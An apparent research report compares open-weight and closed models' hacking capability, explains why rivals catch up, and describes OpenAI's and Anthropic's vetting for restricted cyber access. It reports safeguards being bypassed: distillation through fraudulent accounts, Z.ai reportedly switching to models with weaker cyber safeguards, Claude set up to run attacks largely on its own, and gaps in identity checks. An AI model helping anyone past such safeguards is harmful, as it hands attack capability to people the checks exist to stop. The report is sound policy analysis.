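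Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out on 16 July and quickly replaced GLM-5.2 as the strongest open-weight model for hacking. A joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) still found it significantly below the newest closed models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the figures:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
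| Flaws for which the model achieved full control, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten runs, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. A 10% success rate is poor for a security firm that needs a dependable tool, but an attacker can keep trying. If each run independently had a one-in-ten chance of success, ten runs would give about a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^10). Ten runs are too few to estimate the real rate precisely.

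The security company Irregular found a similar pattern. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes Kimi K3 as a clear improvement on GLM-5.2, which had solved no challenges in one of Irregular's test suites. On the company's harder FrontierCyber set, Kimi K3 made progress but produced no verified solutions.

Moonshot then published the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. So since the summer of 2026, people have been able to download a model that can sometimes attack a small, weakly defended network on its own.

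### How GLM-5.3 can lead one test and still trail

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. The model scored slightly higher than the best closed models on CyberGym, which tests how well models find vulnerabilities. The model's download page, *GLM-5.3*, also lists results for two tests of exploitation, the harder job of turning a vulnerability into a working attack.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
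| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 78.1% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (writing attacks) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 40.0% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (attacks completed in six hours, of 869) | 39 | 130 | 120 | 247 | 293 |

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so an open-weight model had matched the model family that Anthropic restricted in April on CyberGym. But on ExploitGym, Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many attacks as GLM-5.3, and Sol completed more than twice as many.

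CyberGym no longer separates strong models very well, so a one-point lead on it is weak evidence that one model is better. All eight models in Z.ai's comparison scored between 77% and 85%, including GLM-5.2, which was months behind on everything else. On ExploitBench, the scores range from 24% to 78%.

The tests also cover different parts of an attack. Exploiting a flaw usually takes several steps that build on one another, and a failure at any step can ruin the result. Z.ai also set no time limit on CyberGym but allowed two or six hours on ExploitGym, so models could work more slowly on CyberGym.

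A broader index gives a better picture because no single test can decide the result. On that index, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model for hacking in October but only matched the level closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings.

GLM-5.3 had nonetheless improved a lot in two months. AISI had cautioned in July that it couldn't tell from its results whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview made in April. In August, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. The comparison isn't precise, because the set-ups differed (CAISI scored GLM-5.2 three points lower than Z.ai's table does). But it suggests that, on at least one demanding test, an open developer took only a little over four months to reach the capability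 that led Anthropic to restrict a model.

A model can also be months behind the frontier and still be dangerous. Later in October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 per release. This was possible because Mozilla's fixes are public before they ship, and each one shows where the flaw is.

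### Outside hacking

Evaluators have published far less about the lag in other specific skills. Epoch found a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly, an unusual test of visual and spatial understanding. This is some evidence that a lag of around half a year isn't specific to hacking.

There doesn't seem to be a comparable estimate for biology, the other main area where developers block dangerous requests. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, and it answered more of them, and in more detail, than the US models did. But CAISI didn't check whether the answers were right, so the test shows that GLM-5.2 has weaker safeguards but doesn't establish how capable it is in biology. AISI also says its hacking results can't be extended to other fields, so assuming a similar lag in biology would be a guess.

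### Which way the estimates lean

Public benchmarks and developers' own claims can make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. Epoch notes that these models tend to do relatively worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. CAISI's results fit this pattern. GLM-5.2 was 14 points behind Mythos Preview on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, and 38 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. PortBench may also be harder, so tuning needn't explain the whole difference. Z.ai, the model's developer, had placed its coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it scored significantly below Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own test.

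Closed developers also have models that nobody outside can use yet. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, point out that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They assume Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, 114 days before Fable 5 came out, so counting from the end of training would add nearly four months to Fable 5's lead.

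The months before a model's release add to the warning its developer had. They don't affect how long a released capability stays closed, because the public couldn't use the model yet.

Other choices make the lag look too long. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. An evaluator's effort can change results a lot. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measured how long a hacking task could take a human expert before a model's success rate fell to 50%. For GPT-5.3 Codex, that length was 3.1 hours. It rose to 10.5 hours when the researchers re-ran the model's failed tasks with up to 10 million tokens.

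The same study found that this length had doubled every 5.7 months among models released since 2024. The bigger budget was therefore equivalent to about ten months of progress, more than the whole lag in most estimates. An evaluator who gave closed models a bigger budget than open ones could find a lag where none exists. AISI avoided this by giving every model the same token limits. The study estimated that GLM-5, an open-weight model from February 2026, lagged by 5.7 months, or one doubling.

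An open-weight model can also improve after release, since anyone can retrain it or build a better harness around it. Tests run in launch week don't measure these later gains.

The official tests also compare open models with versions of closed models that the public can't use. CAISI's capability tests and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 both ran the US models with the outer layer of safeguards switched off. That is the right way to compare ability, but an attacker who is blocked by a closed model may get more help from a weaker model that answers, so the practical gap for an attacker is smaller than the gap in scores.

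Epoch's four-month estimate for general ability is more likely too short than too long, because the lenient counting rule and benchmark tuning both make the gap look smaller. The hacking estimates are harder to correct, because evaluators may underuse the open models, which would make the gap look larger and offset some of the effect of tuning.

Dating models by their announcement rather than the release of their weights adds a smaller error, which makes the measured lag slightly too short. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights up to 11 days after launch.

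### Is the gap shrinking?

AISI found that downloadable models' lag behind the frontier in hacking fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. This is the best evidence that the gap is shrinking, because the same institute measured both periods.

Cloutier and colleagues make the stronger claim that the time open models take to catch up halves with each era of language models. They divide the history of these models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. For each era, they use typical benchmarks to measure how long open models took to pass the first leading closed model. In the early era, no open model passed GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024. In the reasoning era, DeepSeek took 8.5 months to pass o1-preview. In the current agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

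Three eras are not many to fit a trend to, especially when the analysts chose the boundaries and benchmarks in hindsight, and a fall from 8.5 months to six is well short of a halving. Cloutier and colleagues also acknowledge that Kimi K3 scores higher than Fable 5 on the composite, even though they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work.

By contrast, Epoch's general estimates of the gap grew slightly, from three months to four and from 7 points to 8. The later figure covers only five months, so a couple of well-timed releases could explain the change.

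| Published | Estimate by | What it covers | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability, 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |
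| August 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues | Agent tasks, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 | 5 to 6 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The two sides partly measure different things. Cloutier and colleagues time how long it takes to reach a fixed target, the first model of an era, while Epoch measures the distance to a moving frontier. Open developers could reach each old target sooner without narrowing the gap to the newest closed model, because OpenAI and Anthropic are also releasing models more often. Cloutier and colleagues put the average interval between releases at 51 days in the current era, compared with 213 in the first.

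Cloutier and colleagues also observe that the gap moves in cycles, as one closed developer jumps ahead and the others then work out how. An estimate made just after a jump will therefore show open models much further behind than one made just before the next. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 show that open-weight models were clearly still behind the frontier in hacking. The scores were published less than two weeks after Uren (2026) declared in late June, on the legal and security site Lawfare, that open-weight models had closed the gap.

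The lag is probably shorter than it was in 2023, when no open model was near the frontier. The evidence that it has shrunk further since early 2025 is weak outside AISI's tests, and Epoch's October figure for hacking is at the upper end of AISI's July range.

From now on, some of the measured lag in hacking may be deliberate. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported in October that Moonshot had reduced the offensive hacking ability of its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, adds that the company measured how well the model could write working exploits and reduced that skill ahead of the weights' release, due by 4 November. A low hacking score for such a model would be weak evidence of what its developer can build. Evaluators would also need to find out how cheaply someone with the weights could train the skill back in.

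## Why do rivals catch up so quickly?

Cheaper training and distillation are probably the main reasons the smaller companies that make the best open-weight models catch up so quickly. Large rivals' speed is less surprising. OpenAI has at least as much computing power as Anthropic, so it could build GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out a month after Claude Fable 5, by working on similar ideas at the same time.

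The smaller companies have far fewer resources. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Yet the best open-weight models trail the frontier by only about four to seven months.

### Falling training costs

In 2017, it cost over $1,000 to train a model that could classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy. By 2021, it cost $5. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes such drops in cost to chips that do more calculations per dollar and algorithms that need fewer calculations.

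They write a model's performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)). Here i is the money spent on computing, f_h converts money into calculations, and f_a converts calculations into performance. Both functions rise over time, with two results:

- **Access effect:** reaching a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it.
- **Performance effect:** a given budget buys better performance, so the developers with the most money can keep their lead and reach new abilities first.

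Pilz and colleagues adapted the two effects from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which described them for models that learn from less data.

Suppose one company can spend $1 billion on training, another $100 million and a hobbyist $10,000. The richest company gets a new ability first. By the time the second company can afford that ability, the richest has something better, and the hobbyist gets the original ability later still. An ability can spread widely while the leader stays as far ahead as before. The lead can grow if the leader also spends more. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million.

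The leader loses its advantage only when extra performance stops being useful. For instance, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and nobody gains much from a better one. The same can be true of misuse, because an attacker only needs a model that is good enough for the job. The access effect eventually provides one, however far ahead the frontier has moved.

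But costs fall too slowly to explain the short lag by themselves. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that chips' performance per dollar doubled about every two years, and that the computing needed to reach a given ImageNet score halved every nine months. Together, these trends cut the cost of training a model to a given level about 3.6-fold a year (2^(12/24) × 2^(12/9)). At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would take about 22 months to reach the leader's current level.

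The rate for language models may be different, and a developer with a growing budget would catch up sooner. But something else must have helped DeepSeek, which released R1 only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. Epoch AI estimates that R1 used about a tenth as much computing as o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative.

### Distillation

Distillation, in which a student model learns from a stronger teacher model's answers, probably helped rivals catch up. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that the term originally referred only to training the student to match the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible answer. Users of a closed model generally can't see those probabilities.

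A model's written answers are most useful for training another model if they include the reasoning behind them, because the second model can then learn how to work through a problem. Anthropic therefore shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text.

Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but some have been accused of distilling competitors' models without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic, MiniMax was responsible for 13 million of these exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model partway through, MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

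The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, are much larger:

| Accused developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

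The table is a poor guide to which company relied on Claude most, because the attributions are Anthropic's own and the periods differ. Anthropic says the exchanges include customer requests as well as questions written for training. It says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers its answers and kept some of the exchanges as training data.

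OpenAI has made similar accusations. Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026) describes a memo in which OpenAI warned US lawmakers about DeepSeek. In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had used OpenAI's models to train Kimi K3, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. By 30 September, OpenAI was accusing Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

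The accused companies have said little. TechInformed reported that none of the three companies named in February had responded publicly. In June, the Chinese state-run Global Times covered a further accusation, against Alibaba, in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Alibaba hadn't replied to the newspaper by publication. The article quotes Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common industry technique and the complaint an attempt to hold China back. The Chinese government calls such claims "groundless".

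When White House officials accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to make Kimi K3, Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Xian counted from Fable 5's return on 1 July and left out the three days it was on sale in June. Even including those days, Fable 5 was available for less than three weeks before Kimi K3 came out, so it is unlikely to be the source of much of Kimi K3's ability. This doesn't rule out older Claude models, which Anthropic says Moonshot had been using for months.

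Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer get close to the frontier across a broad range of tasks with several times less computing, though probably not ten times less. The evidence is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini is plausibly several times smaller than GPT-5, yet people comparing the two models' answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time.

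The savings can be much larger for a narrow skill. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the small model kept most of R1's ability in mathematics, scoring 83.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems, against R1's 97.3%. But it lost most of R1's ability on GPQA Diamond's science questions, scoring 33.8% against 71.5%.

DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens of R1's output for this. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude by February, so the campaigns Anthropic described were probably large enough to matter.

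Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helps build Olmo, thinks distillation matters less than it used to. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he explains that developers mainly use a teacher model's answers to start a model off in a new area. They then put the model through a long period of reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. As developers do more of this, the distilled answers account for less of the final result. The strongest model also isn't always the best teacher. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly argues that distillation gives a useful head start but that Chinese developers would keep progressing without it.

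Anthropic, by contrast, says these companies' advances depend "in significant part" on American models. It also says its own experiments achieved a significant improvement with fewer exchanges than the companies had collected. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls on chips, so it has reasons to emphasise distillation, much as Lambert has reasons to play it down.

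If distillation cuts the computing a rival needs by a factor of four to six, the 22 months above fall to roughly five to nine. That range overlaps with the measured lag, but the inputs are too rough for the overlap to confirm anything. It does suggest that falling costs and a modest effect from distillation would be enough to explain the lag, without assuming that Chinese models are simply copies.

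Staged release can keep rivals from training their own models on a new model's outputs (distillation). Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. But a rival can usually find another model to learn from. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* notes that the American company Thinking Machines trained its model Inkling partly on text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which was legal because Kimi K2.5 is open. The blog Interconnected expects that even a complete end to distillation would set some Chinese developers back only temporarily, and would hurt the independent ones most.

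### Further training of the same base model

Developers first train a base model on enormous amounts of text, then train it further (post-training) to make it good at particular kinds of work. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report from Z.ai, describes a base model whose training began with 27 trillion tokens. A developer that already has a strong base model can skip the first stage and improve the model much faster.

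Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3. It kept the base of GLM-5.2 from two months earlier and *GLM-5.3* attributes every gain to post-training. The gains were large in hacking, where the ExploitBench score more than doubled, and in other long tasks:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal Bench 3.0 (tasks on a computer's command line) | 4.6 | 28.3 |
| SWE-Marathon (long programming projects) | 19.4 | 42.5 |
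| AutomationBench (automating office work) | 26.2 | 48.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions in many subjects) | 54.7 | 62.5 |

The exam score rose least. Post-training may have mainly improved the model's ability to apply its existing knowledge over many steps, which would fit the large improvement in exploitation. But Z.ai ran most of these tests itself, and a developer can aim post-training at the kinds of tasks they contain.

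Z.ai says GLM-5.3's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Axios reported that the company had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, so the ability wasn't entirely accidental. Hacking suits this kind of training because a computer can check whether an attempt worked.

Post-training can also include distillation, so the two are hard to separate. Anthropic says that before the launch, Z.ai built hacking exercises from public data on vulnerabilities and had another American company's top model solve them. Anthropic also says Z.ai had first tried Fable 5 but gave up because of its cyber safeguards, then chose models whose safeguards it judged weaker. If so, the safeguards protected Fable 5's hacking skill from copying, but Z.ai got similar help elsewhere.

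GLM-5.3 shows how much a developer can add to an existing base model in two months, but not how much Z.ai could have added alone. Even so, a company planning a staged release could be surprised if it expects rivals to catch up only with their next base model, because an update to the current one may be enough.

### Ideas, staff and knowing it can be done

A developer that sees a rival succeed knows which approach is worth money and effort. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built RoseTTAFold within seven months. The team knew AlphaFold 2's general design but not the details. Its model scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1, and Epoch AI has heard second-hand that Anthropic built one in about two weeks.

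Companies publish less about their methods than they used to. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but revealed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think efficiency improvements now spread mainly when employees change companies. Chinese developers still share more. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) writes that these developers deliberately build on one another's published work, whereas sharing in Silicon Valley happens more through friends talking after work.

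Epoch AI doubts that borrowing ideas can make up for having a tenth of the computing power. The leading companies can read open research too, and they pay early-career researchers more, with salaries of around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. A company that learned a rival's method on release day would still need perhaps three months to train a new model with it. Z.ai and MiniMax also use much more computing power on experiments than on training their final models, which they wouldn't need to do if they could copy their rivals' findings.

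Borrowed ideas probably matter most just after a breakthrough like reasoning, when one idea is worth a lot of computing.

### Better harnesses

A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to work through many steps. A better harness can make a model more useful without further training. Cloutier and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on their tests, yet they considered Opus the better product, partly because Anthropic's harness was better.

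A harness is also easy for rivals to use. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3's hacking tests in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. Attackers have free alternatives. In November 2025, Anthropic described how a suspected state-sponsored group had set up Claude to carry out attacks largely on its own. By September 2026, it reported that publicly available hacking frameworks reproduced much of that set-up.

It is much less clear how much a harness can improve a weaker model. The Chinese security company 360 said in June that its Tulongfeng system, which combines AI models with security data and automated tools, matched Mythos at finding vulnerabilities. Baptista and Chen note that nobody had independently verified this claim, and 360 has an obvious interest in making it.

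*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* comes closest to measuring how much a harness helps. It reports that GPT-5.3 Codex could handle hacking tasks about three times as long when it had more tokens to work with. The test varied the token budget, but a model needs a decent harness to use a large budget well. Harnesses might help open-weight models most on long attacks, such as the one on AISI's simulated network, but only if the models stall there because they lose track of the plan.

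### Why companies give strong models away

Catching up would matter less for staged release if rivals kept their models closed and expensive. Many don't, mostly for commercial reasons.

A free chatbot attracts people who may later subscribe, and the company can show ads to those who don't. Users also provide data. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi extended a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model partly to collect developers' requests, which it could then send to Claude.

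For a young company, publishing a strong model can bring in more money from investors than from customers. Z.ai had $106 million in revenue in 2025, but its market value at times exceeded $127 billion in 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Its shares then fell 40% in two days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Moonshot was worth over $20 billion in May, with annual recurring revenue of just over $200 million (Gordon, 2026). When valuations are this high relative to revenue, a company that delays a release by several months for safety reasons risks losing far more in valuation than in sales.

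Chinese companies also accept thin profits to win users and make their models the standard others build on, according to Fortune (2026). This seems to be working. In July 2026, the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). OpenRouter's figures overstate Chinese models' share of the whole market, because most people who use Claude don't go through it.

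Companies with a cloud business have another reason to publish their models, since customers who want to run a large open model often need to rent computers. But anyone can host an open model and charge for access. Fireworks, a company that does this, processed over 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice what OpenAI's API handled in late March. Alibaba, which also sells cloud computing, compromises by publishing most of its models and keeping the best ones closed.

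National strategy matters too. Lambert expects governments that want AI under their own control to start from open models, because few countries could build a competitive model from nothing. When a government adopts a foreign model, the developer and its home country gain influence abroad.

These incentives can change quickly. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that open source was the path forward, but by early 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next models closed, at least at first. A developer that is behind has more to gain from publishing its models than one that could charge high prices for the best model available. If an open developer reached the frontier, it might well stop publishing.

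### What slows rivals down

Chips are probably the biggest obstacle. US export controls limit Chinese companies' access to the most advanced ones, and Epoch AI thinks this makes the gap between American and Chinese AI unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years. Z.ai's Tang Jie has said the gap may be widening.

However, the controls don't fully block access to banned chips. The White House has accused Moonshot of accessing banned Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Thailand. Fortune (2026) reports that Moonshot hasn't said what hardware it used for Kimi K3, though it is a partner of Huawei, which makes Chinese alternatives to Nvidia's chips. The chip shortage has pushed Chinese developers to get more out of weaker chips, which may be one reason their models are cheap.

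Running a large model is expensive even after someone has paid to train it. Kimi K3 launched at the highest price yet for a Chinese model, though still about half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. When the weights are published, whoever runs the model must still pay the cost of running it.

The leaders can protect their lead by keeping their methods secret and reserving their best models for internal use or selected customers. Restricting access helps prevent rivals from training on those models' outputs, while the leaders can use the models to speed up their own research. In April 2026, Epoch AI considered the research speedup noticeable but small, and expected it to grow within a few years. If it does, the gap could widen even if rivals get as many chips as the leaders.

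## How do companies check who may use a restricted capability, and how well do the checks work?

OpenAI and Anthropic check people's identity, employer and account security before unlocking abilities they block for everyone else. The checks are fairly good at tying an account to a real person or company. They are much less useful for judging what that person intends to do, so both companies also monitor approved users and give most of them only part of what the model can do.

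### One applicant's route through OpenAI's programme

A freelance security researcher might want GPT-6 Sol to write a working attack that uses a published flaw, to test whether the patch on their own server holds. The request will probably fail from an ordinary account, but the researcher can apply for Daybreak Blue, the lower of OpenAI's two levels of vetted access for security work.

According to OpenAI, before starting the identity check, an individual researcher needs a paid plan, a stricter login setting called Advanced Account Security, and at least one physical security key, a small device that plugs into a computer. Nobody can copy the login credential off the key, so a passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count.

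OpenAI runs the identity check through an outside company, Persona. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, the process includes a government ID, know-your-customer (KYC) checks and other signs of trustworthiness, such as the condition of the applicant's device.

OpenAI then reviews the application. It may ask what defensive work the applicant does, and it weighs the results of the identity check, the risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". If OpenAI rejects the application, support staff can't overturn the decision or explain the checks behind it.

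Daybreak is off by default, so an approved researcher still has to switch it on. GPT-6 Sol then refuses fewer requests, though some blocks remain. The researcher may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not share or resell the access. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for Blue users.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how approval affected which requests the models would fulfill in May. The standard GPT-5.5 refused to write a demonstration attack for a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, but the version for vetted users wrote it. The vetted version also refused when asked to use the attack on a live website. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, complied and built the tool.

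Blue makes almost no difference to the riskiest requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often models respond to requests for things like chains of exploits and ways around login checks:

| Model and access, August 2026 | Advanced requests completed |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
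| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

An impostor who passes the individual check therefore gains something, but less than the name "trusted access" suggests. Blue removes the outer layer of safeguards from a model that is very good at finding flaws, which helps attackers even if the model refuses to chain those flaws together.

Daybreak Red, the higher level, is open only to organisations, with exceptions for a few individuals. Access to its strongest model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval, and the model's API works only from approved network addresses.

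### How OpenAI's programme grew

OpenAI introduced its first identity check of this kind in April 2025, when it began asking API customers to verify their organisation with an individual's government ID before they could use some of its newest models. The check had little to do with security research.

OpenAI launched its security programme in February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). It reasoned that a user who asks it to "find vulnerabilities in my code" may want to patch the code or break into it. A filter that looks only at the request will therefore either help some attackers or block some defenders. Knowing who is asking gives the company another basis for deciding whether to allow the request.

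In April, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled software without its source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced a plan to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets to use them. The Blue and Red levels followed in August.

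By September, thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). That is well beyond the hundreds of teams in the April plan.

While the programme grew, OpenAI made its top level harder to enter. In August it described both Blue and Red as available to approved individuals, but by late November individuals could apply only for Blue. It also made hardware keys compulsory for individuals, but postponed the deadline from 1 September to 1 October.

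### Anthropic's version

Anthropic introduced its Cyber Verification Program in April 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7. At first it had a single level and didn't include Mythos. Since October it has had three levels, which do include the newer Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets them out:

| Level | Typical work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
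| Defense | Analysing malware, confirming flaws, responding to break-ins | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

An individual shows a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, Anthropic also asks for evidence of a professional record, and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. A small firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive-security certificates, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past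 year.

This tests an applicant's profession more strictly than an ID check does, and probably better, because a record that other people can confirm is harder to invent than a job title. But Anthropic relies on applicants' own statements about their security measures. For instance, an organisation seeking Red Team Access declares that it runs background checks and uses company-controlled devices.

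Anthropic publishes much less about vetting in biology. In August, it said its Fable models would keep blocking professional biology and drug-development questions. It was setting up an access programme for life scientists with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. The programme was still invite-only in early September, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). Through an older route, Anthropic staff vet users by hand, checking whether their organisation is legitimate, whether they comply with Anthropic's policies and how secure their information is.

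Both companies also let security firms build the restricted models into products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that risk is highest when a user can steer the model directly. A customer who receives only a list of suggested patches can't ask for an attack instead. This seems to reduce the problem of verifying identity somewhat for routine work, since the company has to trust the firm that built the product more than each of that firm's customers.

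 Vetting one firm can cover thousands of its customers this way.

Google has said less publicly about how it vets users. In April 2025 it announced Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental security model, and offered it free for research to selected organisations, professionals and non-profits. Google's cloud service, like Amazon's and Microsoft's, offers Anthropic's models, but customers there still apply to Anthropic for reduced safeguards. Developers that publish their models' weights can't check users, so they can only weaken the model for everyone, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

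### What a check establishes

A successful check gives a company reasonable evidence that a named person exists and controls the account. With business records, it can also show that the person works for a real security firm. If the account is later involved in an attack, the company knows whom to ban and can give the police a name. The risk of being identified probably deters some people, mostly those within reach of police who would act on the name.

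These checks do not reveal intent. A criminal with a clean record and a genuine passport would pass the ID check. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states that the measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and presents them as one layer among several.

A check also covers only a person's circumstances at the time it is done. An approved employee can change jobs, fall into debt or come under pressure from a government. Anthropic and OpenAI try to catch later misconduct by monitoring use, which is why Anthropic normally requires everyone in its programme to let it retain their data.

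Approval also doesn't guarantee that the approved person is the one using the account. A hardware key makes it much harder for a remote thief to use the account, but it doesn't help if the owner hands over the key or lets someone else use an open session. In organisations, one approval can cover many people. On Anthropic's Team plans, Defense Access applies to every user in the organisation, including those who do no security work. At the higher levels, administrators may add only members of the team named in the application. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back under.

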